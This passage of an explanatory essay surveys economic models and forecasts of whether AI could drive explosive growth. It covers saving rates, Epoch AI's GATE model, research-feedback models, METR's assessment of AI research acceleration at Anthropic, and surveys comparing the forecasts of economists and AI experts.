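By one estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the number of people in the US labour force. Explosive growth would have to begin with a very large increase in chip production.

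### How much people would have to save

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh 2024), fast growth comes mainly from saving. Korinek and Suh sort tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that AI takes over harder tasks as computing power grows. If there are always some tasks still too hard for machines, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at about 2 percent a year. If there is a hardest task and AI can do it within 20 years, growth settles at 18 percent a year. If AI can do it within five years, growth speeds up earlier.

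In the long run, their growth rate is

*g* = (*A* − ρ − δ) / η

*A* is the output from each dollar of capital, assumed to be 50 cents, and δ is 10 percent. ρ (rho) measures people's impatience and is 4 percent. η (eta) measures how much people dislike having less to spend now than they will have later, and is 2. The growth rate is therefore (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2, or 18 percent a year.

Growth of 18 percent a year requires people to invest 56 percent of output, because 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18. Before automation, they invest roughly a quarter, and the economy already makes 46 cents of output per dollar of capital. So AI barely changes *Y*/*K* in this model, but it stops *Y*/*K* from falling. That keeps the return on investment at 40 percent a year after wear, and people respond by saving more than twice as much. If they kept saving 27 percent, roughly what the world saves now, the same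 fully automated economy would grow at 3.5 percent a year.

A return of 40 percent would encourage saving. Income would also shift from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But people who expect to be ten times richer in 15 years have less reason to save now, and growth in the model depends heavily on how they weigh this, which η represents. Growth would be 9 percent with η at 4 and 25 percent with η at 1.45, the value Epoch AI uses in its own model.

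### Fast growth before full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to predict when all this would happen. It models a loop in which investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and software. Some of the resulting computing power trains AI systems, which raises the share of tasks they can do. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips.

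GATE calculates output using a Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour. Labour is a combination of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between them, twice what Jones and Tonetti assume. Apart from AI, technology does not improve. An imaginary planner who knows exactly how AI will develop makes all the investment decisions.

Summaries of GATE give different growth figures because Epoch AI has published results from two versions of the model. In the default version, Epoch says, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and reaches 30 percent when it has automated between 50 and 70 percent. A more cautious version adds three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors aren't sure that full automation is possible, and people whose work AI takes over can't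 switch to other tasks. In that version, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent only around full automation. Cunningham quotes the 20 and 12 percent figures side by side, which makes growth appear to slow as automation advances.

The high growth at 30 percent automation comes mostly from a one-time rise in output that happens very quickly. If digital workers became unlimited in 30 percent of tasks and all human workers moved to the other 70 percent, GATE's production formula would give 80 percent more output, before any increase in other capital. That would add about 22 percentage points a year to growth if it took three years, and 6 if it took ten. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the gain in output would be 39 percent instead of 80. So the growth rate depends on how fast the share of automated tasks is rising, as well as on the share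 itself.

Growth rises fast in GATE because the planner invests so much in AI: $25 trillion in 2025 in the default version, or about a quarter of world output. That version predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch calls far too aggressive to be plausible. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.4 percent. Even when the model includes investor uncertainty and weaker rewards for research, AI investment starts at 15 percent of world output. Epoch thinks the gap between modelled and actual investment may partly mean that the world invests too little, but accepts that investors may see problems the model leaves out.

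One such problem is physical work. The model assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when in practice it would often need robots, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement accompanying the paper. Epoch AI puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent 3 percent, but advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

Cunningham lists GATE's forecast as growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. He also quotes Ege Erdil, who led the work on the model, as saying that he doesn't personally predict US growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years. Erdil expects growth that fast to take longer and isn't certain the model is right.

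### Forecasts from the AI industry

Some people in the AI industry are less cautious. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) collect several examples. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a social media post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post.

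Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 percent a year. His words could also mean two or three doublings over the whole decade, or growth of 15 or 23 percent a year. By the growth formula, doubling every year would require something like investing half of all output and getting $2.10 a year from each dollar of capital. AI workers and their equipment would then have to earn back their cost in less than six months.

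The best support for these forecasts is how fast AI is improving. Moll and Imas themselves think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But a forecast of growth also needs assumptions about costs, saving and robots, which an interview or a social media post doesn't provide. Amodei's range has some support from his company's economic model, though Moll and Imas point out that the model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

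They suggest that people who work on AI may be extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Motivated reasoning and the elegance of growth theory might also influence their views. These guesses about why people hold a view don't show that it is wrong.

### Five assumptions that may not hold

Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. They say an undergraduate version of Solow's model produces it once capital can replace labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have bet money against the most extreme outcomes.

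They recommend considering how much richer people will become before considering growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Because growth would have to build up from about 2 percent, it would need to exceed these rates in later years to reach the same levels. At 30 percent a year, the economy would be 51 times as large after 15 years.

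In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The two sides differ most clearly in their assumptions about speed. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could plausibly take at most 30 to 40 years from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. In their illustration, full automation eventually multiplies output by 100, which is 12 percent growth a year if spread evenly over 40 years. They expect growth to be slow at first and very fast at the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the bottlenecks. Both sides could be right about different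 periods, since Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu are asking about the whole century.

Regulation could slow growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu answer with the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out both, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the bans. The example suggests that countries can't keep a valuable technology to themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or courts would adopt one.

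The assumption about spending is partly the problem of weak links. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services that people value because another person provides them, and scarce physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even if people insisted on human labour for a quarter of all tasks, and found it very hard to substitute other things, output could still grow about eightfold. That would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about eight years.

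Scarce inputs would slow growth gradually if other inputs could partly replace them. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that 10 percent of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Growth eventually stops, but by their formula, output per dollar of capital falls by only about a fifth each time capital grows tenfold. If capital grew at 30 percent a year at first, it would still grow at about 23 percent a year after the first tenfold increase.

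Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about land and energy. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries around a thousand times as much energy as people use. If the economy needed land in proportion to its output, it could grow by 30 percent a year for about 16 years before land ran out. In practice, getting permission for power stations and building them could hold growth back long before the world ran short of sunlight.

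Most growth models assume that whatever people save turns into investment, so it is easy to miss the question of who buys the output. In these models, output can keep growing at 30 percent a year only if companies add machines and AI workers at about the same rate, and companies will do that only if they expect to sell the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a related objection, that AI workers don't add consumers the way extra people do, so the same people would each have to consume far more. They reply that the rich already consume many times as much as the average person, so output could grow a great deal before people ran out of things to want. They concede that explosive growth would be much harder if AI couldn't speed up research.

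In the growth formula, cyberattacks would have the same effect as capital wearing out faster. If they destroyed 5 percent of capital every year, growth would be 5 percentage points lower. That would reduce 30 percent growth to 25 percent, but it would eliminate all the growth in Moll and Imas's baseline.

Their claim that all five assumptions have to hold is too strong in the case of research. Neither Korinek and Suh's 18 percent nor Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent requires technology to improve, because the accumulation of AI workers is enough. These models instead require cheap AI workers and a lot of saving, and faster research would make both easier to achieve.

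A critique from the Foundation for American Innovation describes the studies by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves acknowledge that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### How fast an economy can build

Benjamin Jones, the economist who reviewed Davidson's work and found 30 percent implausible, raises the problem of *adjustment costs*, the extra expense of expanding quickly rather than slowly. Builders run short of skilled crews, suppliers raise their prices, and a factory may have to stop work while engineers install new equipment.

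GATE includes these costs. In its formula, adding an amount *I* to a capital stock *K* in one year costs

*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*)

where *a* measures how steeply costs rise with speed. (The paper says that a country investing as much as its entire capital stock in a year would lose about 70 percent to adjustment costs. With *a* at 1, the formula gives 27 percent, so 70 must be roughly the share that survives.)

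To increase capital by 30 percent and replace the 5 percent that wears out, a country has to install new capital worth 35 percent of its existing stock. If *Y*/*K* is 1 and there are no adjustment costs, this takes 35 percent of output. With the adjustment-cost parameter *a* at 1, the default in GATE, it takes 41 percent. British data from 1970 to 2000 suggest a value between 1 and 3, and at 3 it takes 53 percent. GATE cites other studies with values as high as 10, at which the country would have to invest 96 percent of its output, leaving 4 percent for everything else. Adjustment costs could therefore be a minor obstacle to 30 percent growth or rule it out altogether, depending on the value of *a*, which economists have measured only in slow-growing economies.

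The fastest growth on record is China's. Its economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, according to Davidson, and by around 15 percent in its best year, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. They argue that explosive growth needs only twice that peak rate, and that AI would help build what that growth requires. Davidson adds that managers already run companies that grow by 30 percent a year.

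China's record shows that a huge economy can grow at about 10 percent a year for decades, which is well above Moll and Imas's baseline. But China was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology and buy machines they had already developed, while the first economy to grow at 30 percent would have nobody to copy. A fast-growing company also depends on outsiders, because it hires people and buys supplies from the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole can't do. In the growth formula, a country that saves 40 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year grows at 10 percent if each dollar of capital produces about 38 cents of output a year. To grow at 30 percent without saving more, it would need 88 cents.

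Davidson's main reply is that growth has risen above its previous range before. By the estimates he uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Someone who had ruled out a tenfold increase because growth had never been that fast would have been wrong each time. Those increases took centuries or millennia, though, so they are better evidence that 30 percent growth is possible than that it could happen in the 2030s.

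Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that anyone who puts the chance below 20 percent is too confident. People who work on these models expect slower growth in the nearer future than the default version of GATE predicts. In a podcast about AI in 2040, researchers at Epoch AI discussed their forecast that growth could reach 10 percent a year by 2035. One of them expected economists to call the figure insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low.

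## Does a larger research workforce speed up growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 30 percent growth a year assumes that AI workers invent nothing. But some AI workers would do research, which can raise output per person in a way that extra drivers or clerks can't.

If the imaginary country of 100 people doubles its workforce, each worker has half as many machines as before but still has full use of double-entry bookkeeping and any better method the newcomers invent. Economists call ideas *nonrival* because any number of people can use one at the same time. A country with twice the workers and twice the machines can double its output using the ideas it already has, so any new ideas from the extra workers also raise output per worker.

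### What doubling the researchers adds

Economists often describe research with this equation:

new ideas per year = *a* × *R*^λ × *Q*^φ

*R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *a* is a constant. *Q* is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP. λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and less than 1 if they duplicate some of each other's work. φ (lowercase phi, unrelated to Jones and Tonetti's Φ) is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

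Dividing by *Q* gives the growth rate of ideas. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, that rate is *aR*/*Q*³. When *Q* rises by 1 percent, *Q*³ rises by about 3 percent, so research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent a year. Economists call this a *semi-endogenous growth model*. Research produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, so a one-time increase in their number doesn't change it.

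Suppose research effort is growing by 3 percent a year and ideas by 1 percent. If research effort suddenly doubles and then keeps growing by 3 percent a year, the growth of ideas jumps to 2 percent, then slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas per year | Extra ideas compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% |
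| 20 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% |
| In the long run | 1.0% | 26% |

The boost ends when *Q*³ is twice what it would have been, which makes *Q* 26 percent higher (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). Over the first 30 years this adds about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth. The match with Cowen's figure is a coincidence, since he doesn't use this model.

Higher TFP also attracts investment, which eventually brings the gain in output per worker to 41 percent. If the whole labour force doubles, researchers included, total output therefore ends up 2.8 times as large instead of twice. Output per person rises by 41 percent if the new workers are people with the usual number of dependants, and by 183 percent if they are AI.

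The gain would be smaller if only the United States doubled its research workforce, because the country also uses ideas developed abroad. If Americans did a third of the world's research, doubling the number of American researchers would eventually raise the world's stock of ideas by 10 percent.

On the other hand, AI workers need not be spread across jobs in the same proportions as people. Research and development takes up about 3 percent of the economy. If it also employs 3 percent of workers, and every new AI worker went into research, research effort would rise 34-fold. According to the equation, leaving out the rest of the world, the stock of ideas after ten years would then be more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. But λ is unlikely to stay at 1 through such an increase, because 34 teams working on the same problem would often find the same answer.

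### Do more people mean more ideas?

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, φ is 1, so the growth rate of ideas is *aR* and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles growth. Cowen told Patel that he didn't think the data had validated Romer's model, and the evidence supports him on this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate that US research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet growth has not risen. They calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate. Their figures imply a φ of about −2 for the whole economy if λ is 1.

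Cowen also rejects the semi-endogenous version, which Chad Jones developed in response to this problem. He called it "far too much a one-factor model". He said the world's effective population, measured by purchasing power, has grown enormously, but many fields have not become more innovative, and most were becoming less so until a few years ago. He thinks innovation depends on the quality of the best people and institutions.

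A negative φ predicts disappointing innovation despite more people, so that observation doesn't count against Jones. Renaissance Florence is not much of a counterexample either, because an equation for the world's total stock of ideas can't predict which city will produce them. Cowen's point about quality is stronger. If progress depends on a few exceptional people, the number of researchers is a poor measure of *R*, and adding average ones might do little.

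Cowen described very successful people as rare combinations of eight or nine strong traits, of which intelligence is only one. Patel replied that AI systems could have the other traits too, and Cowen agreed that they would be smart and conscientious. Companies could also copy an AI system that had all these traits, so exceptional researchers would no longer be scarce, though good institutions still could be.

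The best evidence that population matters covers much longer periods. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The order fits the theory, but with so few regions, differences in crops, animals and climate could also explain it.

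Both sides could accept that a larger population produces more ideas over centuries and still disagree about the next 20 years. The semi-endogenous model also gives a reason to expect slower growth without AI. If the number of researchers grew by 1 percent a year instead of 3, the growth of ideas would eventually fall to a third of a percent. Some of the work of AI researchers would then only replace work that a faster-growing population would have done.

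### When research pays for more research

The analysis so far covers only a one-time increase in the number of researchers. If AI can do research, a country can spend part of its extra output on more AI researchers, which find more ideas and raise output again.

In the worked example, doubling research raises output by 41 percent in the long run. If the country spends a constant share of its output on AI researchers and their price doesn't change, it can then afford 41 percent more of them. The additional researchers raise output by another 19 percent, which pays for 19 percent more research. Each round is smaller than the last, so growth from this feedback eventually levels off, with research four times as large as it would have been and output twice as large.

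For growth to accelerate instead, a 1 percent increase in research has to raise output by more than 1 percent. In the example it raises output by only half a percent. Three changes could push this figure above one:

- **Ideas are easier to find.** The loop accelerates if φ is above −0.5 instead of at −2.
- **Machines do more of the production.** Each improvement in TFP then leads to more investment, because a country can build machines but can't build people. With φ still at −2, the loop accelerates once machines earn more than two thirds of the income from production, compared with the textbook one third.
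- **Research makes AI researchers cheaper.** The same budget then buys more of them each year.

Korinek and Suh prove a general version of the second case. In their model, technology and output grow to infinity in a finite time once machines do enough of production and research. Enough automation of production leads to this result whatever finite values the other two parameters take.

The third case looks plausible for computing because chip density has grown much faster than the research effort behind it. Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had doubled about four times over that period while density had doubled about 20 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. In the economy as a whole, at a φ of −2, a doubling of research effort goes with only a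 third of a doubling of TFP. If AI researchers needed nothing but chips, and the old trend continued, each doubling of chip research would improve chips by more than enough to double the research again.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one semi-endogenous model. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth keeps accelerating if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work in other sectors leads within six years to a *singularity*, a point at which growth becomes infinite.

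That date depends on past AI trends continuing far beyond the historical record. The condition for acceleration is more useful than the date because economists can try to measure each part of it. The result also doesn't require AI to do most jobs outside software, so someone who doubts that robots will arrive soon could still expect an explosion.

### Tasks that AI can't do in research

Research has weak links too. To develop a cancer drug, scientists have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Even if AI could predict protein structures perfectly, scientists would still have to run the tests.

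Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI speeds up progress in a field. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. If machines account for 20 percent of a laboratory's spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up progress by about 2 percent. The next improvement helps less, because machines' share of the laboratory's spending shrinks as they improve.

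His formula also gives the effect of AI that becomes infinitely good at its tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.3, progress becomes 2.7 times as fast when those tasks took up half of research spending, and 27 times as fast when they took up nine tenths. These gains are larger than those Jones and Tonetti find for GDP, partly because laboratories can spend the money they save on the tasks that people still do.

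The faster progress then slows as new ideas become harder to find. With φ at −2, making research 2.7 times as fast eventually leaves the stock of ideas 39 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. To keep growth high, AI would have to keep taking over new research tasks. Similarly, in Davidson and Halperin's model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

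### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI research is the field where AI has the best chance of speeding up its own development, and the AI company Anthropic let METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, check whether this has begun. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

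The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index of test scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

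Doubling the speed of AI progress probably takes far more than twice the research labour. Researchers improve software, but AI progress also depends on the amount of computing power used for training. Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because ideas get harder to find.

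She estimates that the λ of 1 in the worked example is far too high for AI research. She also thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired, since ten colleagues get less done together than one person working ten times as fast. A given amount of AI labour might therefore help research more than the same amount of human labour.

There is some dispute about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which a company has a strong incentive to increase when its researchers become more productive. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration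 below 50 percent. In the formula he uses, doubling research labour alone speeds up software progress by 46 percent, and doubling both labour and experimental compute speeds it up by 100 percent.

METR saw nothing likely to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the doubling rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, which implied that extra labour would achieve little without extra computing power. This argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that computing power grew too. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and that the evidence on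 whether AI research will keep accelerating "could go either way".

### Hypotheses waiting for experiments

Outside AI research, the gains so far look smaller. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Most of that time goes back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, the saving amounts to about 21 percent more research labour. With λ at 1 and φ at −2 in the equation, the same gain for every researcher in the world would raise the growth of ideas from 1 percent to 1.2 percent at first and leave the stock of ideas about 7 percent higher in the long run.

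That calculation treats saved hours as extra scientists, but AI saves time only on some tasks. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that for 44 percent the main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output.

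Benjamin Jones's model implies that a backlog will grow when AI improves only the early stages of research. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists have to make a protein in a laboratory to test a prediction about it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built fully virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that machines can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

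Records of how scientists use AI support the same conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), with Benjamin Jones among its lead authors, covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists in that study use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they consider hardest.

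All three studies involve companies that sell AI, and they describe people who may use it more than most. Hall notes that Codreanu's team recruited scientists through online panels, which could over-represent frequent users. Liao and colleagues' survey respondents, 98 percent of whom expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, are therefore not a neutral sample. But this bias would tend to exaggerate AI's benefits, which makes the reports of growing backlogs more convincing.

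### From better AI to higher GDP

METR measured test scores, and a model can improve twice as fast on tests without adding twice as much to the economy. Chad Jones makes the same point about computers, which have not raised their owners' productivity in proportion to the number of transistors.

Hulten's theorem gives a rough estimate of the difference. If a country spends 3 percent of its GDP on AI, about what US businesses spend on computers, and the same AI work gets 20 percent cheaper each year, AI adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. If AI research doubles its speed and the cost falls by 40 percent a year, AI adds about 1.2 points. Doubling the pace of AI progress therefore raises growth by only 0.6 points, and by less if people spend a smaller share of their income on AI as it gets cheaper.

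New ideas also take time to reach customers. A drug that AI designs in a week still has to pass clinical trials, and Cowen expects trials and regulation to remain in place however fast the earlier steps become. In Korinek and colleagues' model for Anthropic, faster research likewise has only a small effect on GDP by 2030.

However, the theorem assumes that the set of tasks AI does is fixed. If faster research produces AI systems and robots that can do work that people do now, spending on AI could rise well above 3 percent of GDP even as its price falls, and each further improvement would add more to growth. If spending reached 30 percent of GDP, the same 20 percent yearly fall in cost would add 6 percentage points to growth instead of 0.6.

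## Do the two sides disagree about AI or about the economy?

Someone who expects growth of 3.5 percent a year may think that AI will remain limited for decades, or that it will become very capable but hospitals, builders and governments will take decades to make much use of it. The economist Tom Cunningham, who collected 14 published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over how fast companies will adopt it or how easily it can replace human services.

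Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 co-authors conclude the opposite in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They find that economists who agree on how capable AI will be still disagree about what it would do to growth. If they are right, the dispute could continue even after AI can do most jobs, whereas Cunningham's view implies that forecasts should converge as people learn what AI can do.

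### Fourteen forecasts

The forecasts Cunningham collected range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points of extra growth a year to 30 percent in GATE, and many of them support his view. Economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and got 0.3 and 0.2 points a year, so they differ from Acemoglu in their inputs, not their theory.

Anton Korinek's forecasts support Cunningham too. In 2023 Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson described a scenario in which AI adds about 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, which raises output by 18 percent over ten years. Faster innovation adds another percentage point a year. A year later, Korinek and Suh got growth of 18 percent a year by assuming that AI can do every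 task within 20 years. Korinek could reach both results without changing his mind about economics, because the AI in the second scenario is far more capable.

These forecasts can't settle the question, though, because each forecaster chose both the assumptions about AI and the economic model, and it is often unclear whether an input describes AI or the economy. Acemoglu's assumption that companies will automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could do is partly about the price of AI and partly about how companies behave. The forecasts are also not fully independent. The Bank for International Settlements, for example, assumed a boost of 1.5 points a year because earlier forecasters had estimated roughly that much.

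### Asking the same people about both

Karger and his co-authors asked each person how likely different levels of AI were and how fast the economy would grow at each level. They ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, and it took people eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Most of the analysis combines the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 AI experts.

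Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Most of the economists who took part study growth, technology or AI, and just two came from a list of especially well-known economists. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the answers were weighted to correct for experience and location.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

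- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days and outperform any freelance software engineer, paralegal or customer-service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory.

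In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly people would use it.

| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth if rapid, 2025–29 | Growth if rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
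| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median growth forecasts are all far below 30 percent, even for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. But the AI experts' forecasts varied widely around their median of 5.3 percent. A quarter of these experts expected growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, while three quarters of the economists expected 4.5 percent or less.

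The economists' most common reason for modest forecasts was slow adoption. They expected that, with rapid AI progress, people would use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent by 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or a catastrophe.

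By the authors' calculation, the economists' forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. In Solow's model, about 41 million extra workers would make today's US economy 25 percent larger once capital had caught up. The economists also expect about 6 percent fewer people to be working or looking for work in the rapid scenario, and replacing them would raise the number to about 50 million. That is less than a third of the current labour force, so these economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect than a doubling of labour, even if it could in principle do most jobs.

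### Measuring the disagreement

AI experts expect faster growth in the late 2040s than economists do, mostly because they forecast more growth in each scenario for AI progress. The two groups give the rapid scenario almost the same chance. The median economist expects growth of 2.0 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 2.8 percent if it is moderate and 3.5 percent if it is rapid. The median AI expert expects 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent.

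Weighting these medians by the probabilities each group assigns to the scenarios gives about 2.6 percent for economists and 3.7 percent for AI experts. The economists' figure would rise by only 0.02 percentage points if they adopted the AI experts' probabilities, but by just over one point if they adopted the AI experts' growth forecasts for each scenario.

Karger and his co-authors analysed the disagreement within each group more formally. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. They treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

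| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual uncertainty. The disagreement is almost entirely about how AI affects growth rather than how fast AI progresses.

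The formula behind the last row helps explain why that number is so small:

disagreement about AI = variance of people's probabilities × (growth if rapid − growth otherwise)²

The published results imply that the average economist expects rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2025–29, so economists' views on whether it will happen make little difference to their growth forecasts. Even if half had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen, the formula would attribute a variance of about 0.24 squared percentage points to that disagreement, less than the roughly 0.36 from disagreement about growth within the scenarios.

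The result would be very different in a group that expected rapid AI to transform the economy. The survey paper illustrates its method with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 8 and 6 percent if AI progress is rapid, and who put the chance of rapid progress at 40 and 10 percent. Their disagreement about AI is more than three times as large as their disagreement about its effects. The survey is therefore better evidence of what divides these economists from one another than of what divides them from someone who expects 30 percent growth, especially since its pooled distributions are capped at 10 percent growth to stop a few extreme answers from dominating.

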